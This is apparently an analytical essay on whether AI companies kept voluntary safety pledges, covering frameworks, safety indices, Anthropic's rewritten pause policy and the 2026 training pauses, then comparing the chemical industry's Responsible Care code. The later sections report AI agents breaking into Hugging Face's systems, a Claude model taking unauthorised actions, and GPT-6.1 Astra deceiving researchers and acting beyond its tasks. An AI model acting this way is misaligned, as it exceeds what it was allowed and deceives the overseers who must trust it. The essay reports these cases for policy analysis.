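The best-documented lapse concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Asked about this on 2 April, Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card on 16 April that did not mention outside testing, according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Twelve days later, Google added that external testers had taken part, but did not name them.

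Fortune (2025) reported in August that British lawmakers had written to Google, calling the delay a "failure to honour" the company's Seoul commitments. Google's defence doesn't really answer them. It may well have done all the testing it promised, but it had also promised to be open about how it kept its commitments, and for about three weeks the public was using a model with no safety report. However, the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a report on a new model, so the lawmakers relied more on the pledge's purpose than its wording.

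Google wasn't alone. In early 2025, OpenAI released a research tool called Deep Research and published its safety report weeks later, Fortune noted.

xAI published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025 but missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025), which draws on the Midas Project's findings. The company gave no official explanation, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*. METR's December list includes a framework from xAI, so the company did keep this promise, but late.

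It is much harder to show that a company has broken a rule in its own framework than that it has missed a deadline. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking such a rule when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim and said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The dispute mattered more than usual because a breach could have led to fines under a new state law.

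A similar dispute broke out that July. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards before development can continue once a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached that level. The Midas Project's director agreed, based on what he called a plain reading of the framework. Neither could run the tests that would settle the question.

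Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, objects that companies write the standards that others grade them against. Late documents are much easier to spot than skipped tests or ignored thresholds, so we can't use the number of cases that reach the press to estimate how often companies break their promises.

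### What the published frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish its safety framework on time and still promise very little in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in AI and in older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, what it does about them, and who makes the decisions.

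Their standard centres on two measurable conditions. A framework should state what result would show that a model has become dangerous, and what protection must then be in place. For example, it might say that if a model helps novices complete half the steps in making a pathogen, its filters must block 99.9% of such requests before release. An outsider who saw the test results could then tell whether the company had kept its word. If the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards against "severe" risks, an outsider can check almost nothing.

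Most of the frameworks are fairly vague. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored 25% or more for stating how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive in charge of risk.

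Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matches the best existing framework on every criterion. If one company scored 60% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20% and 40%, the peer ceiling would be 50%, the average of 60% and 40%. For the real frameworks it was 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. The peer ceiling is good evidence against a company's claim that a particular commitment is impossible, since a competitor has already made that commitment, but it is weaker evidence that one company could make them all at once.

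The 18% figure doesn't measure how much of the Seoul pledge companies kept. The pledge didn't ask for risk management at the level of a nuclear plant, and a company could fully satisfy it with a framework that scores badly here. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The standard is also largely SaferAI's own, since it is based on a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the researchers. They graded the companies' written commitments, and what the companies actually do may be better or worse.

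The finding about vague wording matters more than the scores. If a framework is too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has followed it, a lack of proven breaches is very weak evidence that the company complied.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

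| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Signed at Seoul | Framework published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No | No |
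| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Yes | No |

Companies did worst on "existential safety", which is their preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape human control. No company got better than a D+ in this area.

The index goes further than the other studies in trying to measure conduct. One area covers safety benchmark results and reported harms, and another covers tests that companies have carried out. Some of the findings relate directly to the pledges. No company had run a human uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without a model's help, on the flagship model under review. Such trials are among the more direct ways to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Almost no company had secured a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.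 OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after the company had been using the model widely internally for some time.

But much of the index, such as its grades for military work and whistleblower policies, has little to do with what companies pledged. The reviewers also marked companies down for weakening their pause commitments, which is changing a promise rather than failing to keep it. So Anthropic's C+ doesn't measure how many promises it has kept.

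Companies can earn marks on the index just for making promises. One indicator partly depends on whether a company signed the Seoul commitments. The institute says the four companies without frameworks gained marks in that area only for signing relevant safety commitments, although it also mentions credit for dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

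The choice of reviewers has also drawn criticism. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the organisation whose lawyer accused OpenAI of crossing its own threshold. This doesn't make the grades wrong, since the people who worry about AI may also be the ones who have studied these policies most closely. But it probably affects how harshly they grade, especially on existential safety, where experts disagree about how large the danger is. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether reviewers who worry less gave higher grades. The ranking of the companies is probably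 more reliable than the grades, because a strict reviewer would tend to lower every company's grade.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add, and called openness a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe". The objection has some force, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and stopping them is very hard once the weights are public. No indicator is devoted to the benefit of letting any researcher examine a model.

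But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, as Meta did while it was still giving away the weights of its Llama models. Mistral may have a framework that the public hasn't seen. It signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which Stelling and colleagues say requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. If so, Mistral is doing more about safety than its F grade suggests, although it still hasn't kept its promise to publish.

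Chinese companies could make a similar complaint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulates advanced AI. The 2026 edition gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them take this into account.

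More seriously, all of these assessments rely on what companies choose to reveal. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. The studies are also less independent of each other than they look. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the top three in both the White House scores and the index, but both sets of researchers read many of the same kinds of company documents. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, so a low grade there is only partly independent of SaferAI's assessment.

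### What the pledges themselves changed

Even a perfect measure of conduct wouldn't show what the pledges caused, because the companies that signed may have been more careful to begin with.

In the index, the seven companies that signed at Seoul average 1.45 points and the two that didn't, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, average 0.67. The pledge may not explain this gap, because both non-signers are Chinese and differ from Anthropic or Google in the laws they operate under, their customers and how much they usually disclose. The closest comparison is between Alibaba Cloud, which scored 0.87, and Z.ai, the only Chinese signer in the index, which scored 0.88. Mistral signed and came last. With so few companies, these scores don't prove that the pledge had no effect, but the gap in averages is weak evidence that it had one.

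The White House scores may also reflect a selection effect. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The early signers had two more months to act, but Wang and colleagues suspect that their business practices fitted the commitments better from the start. Inflection's result supports this suspicion. It was the only early signer with a low score (36.7%, similar to the later group) and the only one outside the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for leading AI developers. The forum's six members had the six highest scores.

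The study could also have given companies points for things they did before they signed. For part of the search, Wang and colleagues asked a search tool what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies signed in July of that year and Apple a year later. Counting earlier actions is reasonable when judging whether companies do what they said they would, but not when judging whether the pledge changed anything. Researchers could better judge the pledge's effect by scoring the documents that existed in June 2023 on the same 30 indicators, then doing the same for similar companies that never signed. None of these studies includes that comparison.

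The most convincing evidence that the pledge had an effect is when companies published their safety frameworks. Anthropic and some other companies already had theirs before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline. Three large companies with different products and strategies are unlikely to have chosen the same few days independently, so the pledge very likely determined when they published.

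It is less clear whether the companies would have published frameworks at all without the Seoul pledge. By the end of 2025, both the European Union and California had laws calling for such frameworks, so the pledge may have brought some publications forward by a year or so. The institute links the fuller versions that companies published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines, so those later improvements can't simply be attributed to the pledge. Publishing a framework on time also may not change how a company treats its models. Cohere's framework was on METR's list within weeks of the deadline, but it scored 8%.

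## What happens to AI pledges when keeping them is costly

Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, but a company that holds back a new model can lose customers, researchers and its place among the leaders. Suppose a company already runs a week of safety tests on every model because its customers ask for the results. If it promises to keep doing this and does so for years, outsiders learn almost nothing about how reliable its promises are. They learn far more the first time a model needs three months of tests while a rival is about to launch.

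The most costly promise to keep is the pause commitment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made in Seoul. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause whether or not their rivals do. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training that summer, so something other than a firm promise can lead a company to pause.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

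Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of AI capability with the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable. The 2023 text, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. This requirement applied whatever other developers did.

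Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps the company plans to take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for what Anthropic calls highly capable models. For now, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a model should make a strong case that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use it, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the findings. If it did all this and found that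 the model still wasn't secure enough, the plan wouldn't require it to stop.

Three further promises limit this freedom, but they depend on what competitors do:

| What Anthropic would need to believe | What it promises to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
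| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose three companies are within a few months of each other, and two have convincing safeguards while the third publishes nothing. Nobody is clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful, so none of these promises requires Anthropic to delay. This is probably the usual situation in AI, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then decide. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous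 anyway, they also need approval from the board and from a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic gave outsiders a larger role at the same time. It promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it removes important details from the public version of a report on a highly capable model, an outside reviewer must see the fuller text and publish an assessment. About once a year, another outsider is to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic thus replaced a strict promise with looser ones that are easier to check. But an outsider could confirm that Anthropic had followed every procedure without finding that its models were safe.

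### What changed at the other three companies

The Future of Life Institute wrote that some of the four companies made their pause commitments conditional on what competitors do. Its reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Some companies may have retreated further than others. In its main recommendations, the institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Meta, to reverse their changes. OpenAI still had its stopping rule for models with "critical" hacking abilities in August 2026. The institute's concern about the company was that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

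The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has defended the general view that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Meta's framework grew more detailed, and the institute credited the company with new provisions on losing control of a model. A framework can therefore become more thorough even as the promise to pause weakens.

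All of these companies except Meta have also expressed support for a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option within days of each other, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. But no company offered to stop first, and the institute pointed out that each proposal required companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify.

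### Why a company might be right to rewrite its promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the public faces the combined risk from every developer. It wrote that if one company stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

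A commenter put rough numbers on this argument below StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. In the commenter's example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. We can add some invented numbers for the effect of a pause:

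| Careful company's choice | Chance that it finishes first | Chance of a good outcome if it does | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Short pause | 65% | 85% | 76% |
| Long pause | 30% | 90% | 69% |

Here a long pause is worse than none, because a careless rival will probably win. But a short pause is better than none, because the company gains more in safety than it loses in competitive position. The argument therefore supports refusing to promise a pause of unlimited length, but not refusing to ever pause alone.

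The company also has to be right that it is more careful than its rivals. If the rivals also have an 80% chance of a good outcome, either pause raises the overall chance to about 83%, compared with 80% for carrying on. Every company that thinks it is the most careful will be tempted to keep going, even though at most one of them can be right.

A company can also justify rewriting a policy by pointing to what it has learned. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, required comprehensive tests every three months. In 2024 the company changed this to every six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power quadrupled, because the shorter schedule had led its teams to test often at the expense of other work. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model reached a certain level of ability to operate and spread independently, because it decided this level was less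 dangerous than it had first thought. Both changes may well have been sensible, but they also made the policy easier to follow, and outsiders usually can't tell how much each reason mattered.

### A promise its maker can change

The obvious objection to letting a company rewrite a promise is that it will do so once the promise starts to matter. In the earlier sign-or-keep example, a company with a 50% chance of exposure kept its promise because keeping it cost 10 units and breaking it cost 15 on average. If the company could openly rewrite the promise and lose only 8 units to criticism and mistrust, it would do that instead. It would still keep a promise that cost 5 units, so the pledge isn't worthless, but it wouldn't keep one that cost more than the 8 units it would lose by rewriting it.

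Anthropic's record somewhat fits this pattern. The company considers it a success that its policy pushed teams to finish safety work they might otherwise have put off. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with putting its planned "ASL-3" safeguards in place, which include filters against requests for help with biological weapons and tighter security. Those safeguards were a real burden, but a much smaller one than stopping while competitors continued. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it has now basically given up on hard commitments.

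Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen". A defender could say it was honest to change the policy in advance rather than break it in a crisis. A critic could reply that the company never let anyone find out whether it would keep its most important promise.

The change also matters because people had relied on the old version. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. After the change, Semafor quoted a board member who contrasted the more flexible approach with tying the company to the mast. If the commenter's memory is accurate, some employees were describing the commitment as much firmer than it was, though this doesn't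 show what Anthropic officially promised.

The Seoul terms let signers change their approach if they explain the change publicly, as Anthropic did. It is unclear whether the terms allow a company to drop the promise to pause or only to change how it carries out that promise, and no outside body has the job of deciding.

### The pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run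 was still on hold on 18 August.

The company reported great expense and delays to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are now expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and because of early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The break-in probably explains the first pause better than the Astra finding does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the break-in forced the company to pause training. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra eight days later.

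Anthropic paused some AI training five months after dropping its unilateral pause commitment. The pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks, following two incidents reported in late July, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

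So Anthropic, which had no firm pledge, apparently paused for at least as long as the company whose framework still had a stopping rule. Two companies are too few to prove much, and their incidents differed in severity. But if written promises were the main cause of the pauses, we would expect Anthropic's to have been shorter.

Pressure from employees may also have contributed to the pauses. After the incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some in the industry credited the letter with the pauses, though the incidents would have given the companies reason to stop anyway. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public, and another break-in could have been very expensive.

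### OpenAI's framework and the Astra models

The best evidence that a written commitment changed a company's conduct comes from Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, a threshold set in advance in its safety framework. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing.

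OpenAI also faced other pressures to delay the release. It was still dealing with the break-in, and critics had accused it in July of ignoring this same threshold. Breaking the commitment could also bring fines under California law, so it was no longer purely voluntary. The federal government seems to have played a smaller part. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release, although the administration was working on a process for evaluating new models at the time.

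The slowdown didn't delay Astra's release for long. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September, 27 days after the August announcement, that a limited group of organisations would get the model first. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the critical threshold and said it had strengthened its protections, including by isolating the model and encrypting saved copies. The framework calls for adequate safeguards, not a minimum delay, so a quick release doesn't prove a breach. But OpenAI decided for itself that the safeguards were adequate, and outsiders can't tell from the length of the delay whether it was right.

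Later that month, OpenAI reportedly cancelled the planned October launch of an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal attributed the decision to safety concerns, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The New York Times also reported that the model didn't meet safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

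A pledge may have contributed to this decision, but commercial self-interest alone could explain it. Customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions and opens applications without permission, especially one designed to work unsupervised for long periods. OpenAI also had other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models the week before the reports. The cancellation would be stronger evidence of restraint if testers had liked the model and it had been dangerous only to other people.

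Government pressure may also have played a part. The reports came out on 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the White House accord. But the timing alone is weak evidence, because the company may have decided well before the press heard of it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

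Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the delay may have little effect on AI progress as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

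The figure is so low largely because Anthropic didn't stop its research. If its researchers spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the next model can make up much of the time lost by starting late. A second measure sounds more modest but could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. For the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, the group estimates delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

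These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group that made them wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has reason to find a six-week delay inadequate. The forecasts also leave out much of the delay's purpose. If better security stops a thief from copying the model, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if AI capabilities arrive just as soon.

Anthropic may not have given up six weeks at all. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell without knowing the original schedule, but independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, whom Anthropic has begun to let in, might be able to. Someone replied that a fake pause would also give staff a reason to blow the whistle.

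If the delay is real, an existing pledge probably didn't cause it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, which sounds like a new decision. The February policy required a delay only in particular competitive situations. The first was one in which Anthropic had a clear lead, and his description of a close race suggests that it didn't.

Amodei also denied that any incident, or credible fear of one, lay behind the decision. This is probably true in the narrow sense, but the summer's events had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as reasons for slowing down. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Anthropic had a firm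 promise to pause during the period when its chief executive saw little use in pausing, and it had dropped that promise by the time he saw more use in it.

Anthropic openly sought political influence as part of its plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law and described Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in the same principles. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Democrats were about to gain power in Washington and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that has already slowed down is in a better position to ask lawmakers to make its rivals do the same.

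The delay may have helped the company commercially too. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though that doesn't show that Anthropic expected the rise. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. Amodei has said that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, so losing that reputation would hurt recruiting. Better protection for its weights guards the company's most valuable property as well as the public.

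Self-interest and genuine concern about the risks could each explain these facts, and Anthropic could have both motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A better test may come soon. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If Anthropic did so while its shares were falling and a competitor was launching a better model, self-interest would be a much weaker explanation.

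## What unchecked codes did in the chemical and food industries

Researchers can compare signers and non-signers in the American chemical industry, which they can't yet do in AI. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted the Responsible Care code, which about 130 companies followed and more than a thousand did not. Both groups had to report their plants' toxic releases to the government every year, so economists could study what happened to pollution after companies promised to reduce it and no outsider checked.

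### How Responsible Care worked

The chemical industry's Responsible Care code came out of the industry's bad reputation after the Bhopal disaster. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people further away judged it by the industry as a whole (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004, *Responsible Care*). A well-run company therefore gained little from its own good conduct unless its competitors improved too. The Canadian industry developed the code first, and the American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, followed.

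The American association made the code a condition of membership. The code's more than 100 management practices covered matters such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution. They required companies to have certain procedures but didn't specify what results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

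Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only the consultant who added up the totals saw how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the association began giving the names of slow companies to a committee of its board, and board members and staff urged those companies to do more. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had never expelled any.

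In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that only 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. When the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

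### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal record of factories' toxic releases. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies and included three years from before the code took effect.

Because some chemicals are far more harmful than others, the researchers weighted each one by how small an accidental spill triggers an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members of the association.

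From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, they had to rely on the few that joined or left during those years. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning it could easily have arisen by chance.

King and Lenox also compared how fast members' and non-members' total emissions fell before and after the code began, which is close to a difference-in-differences method. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. This 9-point gap remained significant when they allowed for permanent differences between companies.

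Even so, the code may not have made its members worse. King and Lenox suggest that it may have led non-members to improve more than members did, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to them. If so, the code could have reduced pollution across the industry and still looked harmful in a comparison of members with non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, though companies had other reasons to cut them, including the public reporting of each plant's emissions.

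Another problem is that companies may have joined because their plants were unusually hard to clean up, in which case slow progress would be a reason for joining rather than a result of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for membership that had nothing to do with conditions at the plant they were studying. In their example, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow has to do that work anyway, joining the code now costs it less. Dow may then join, making its Louisiana plant a member even though nothing has changed there.

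Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an instrument. A hypothetical example with two groups of similar plants shows how an instrument gives an estimate. In the first group, the owners' other plants face strict rules, and 60% of the plants belong to members. In the second, the owners' other plants face lax rules, and 40% belong to members. The first group emits 103 tonnes per plant on average, and the second emits 100. Membership is 20 percentage points higher in the first group and emissions are 3 tonnes per plant higher, so the estimated effect of membership is 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 extra tonnes per plant.

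The published 2013 version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so that increase would cancel three to four years of decline.

This method works only if the pressure in New Jersey doesn't affect pollution in Louisiana except through the code. The estimate would make the code look better than it was if Dow learned cheaper ways to cut pollution in New Jersey and used them in Louisiana, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana.

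The estimate also changed as the study developed. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and in some versions of the analysis it increased air pollution per employee by 7–9%. Before any adjustment, however, air pollution per employee fell faster at member plants (11.8% a year) than at the others (2.6%). So the evidence that the code failed to reduce members' pollution is stronger than the evidence that the code increased it.

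Members got some of the protection they wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the code began than in the years between Bhopal and the code. Less outside pressure could also explain how a code might increase pollution, as in Zhang and Khanna's model.

### The effect on accidents

The evidence on safety is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the code reduced accidents at member plants by 69.3% between 1988 and 2001. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalised at least three.

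In a simple comparison, though, member plants had more such accidents than the others, 1.59 versus 1.12 per 100 plants a year, according to the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's talk *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. But member companies may have had more dangerous plants to begin with. To account for this, the researchers used another instrument, the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. A separate law required companies to cut those pollutants, so a company that released a lot of them already had to do some of what the code required, and joining took less extra work. The equipment that cleans exhaust gases does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the law shouldn't have affected accidents directly.

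They used this method to estimate how often accidents would have happened at the member plants without the code:

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
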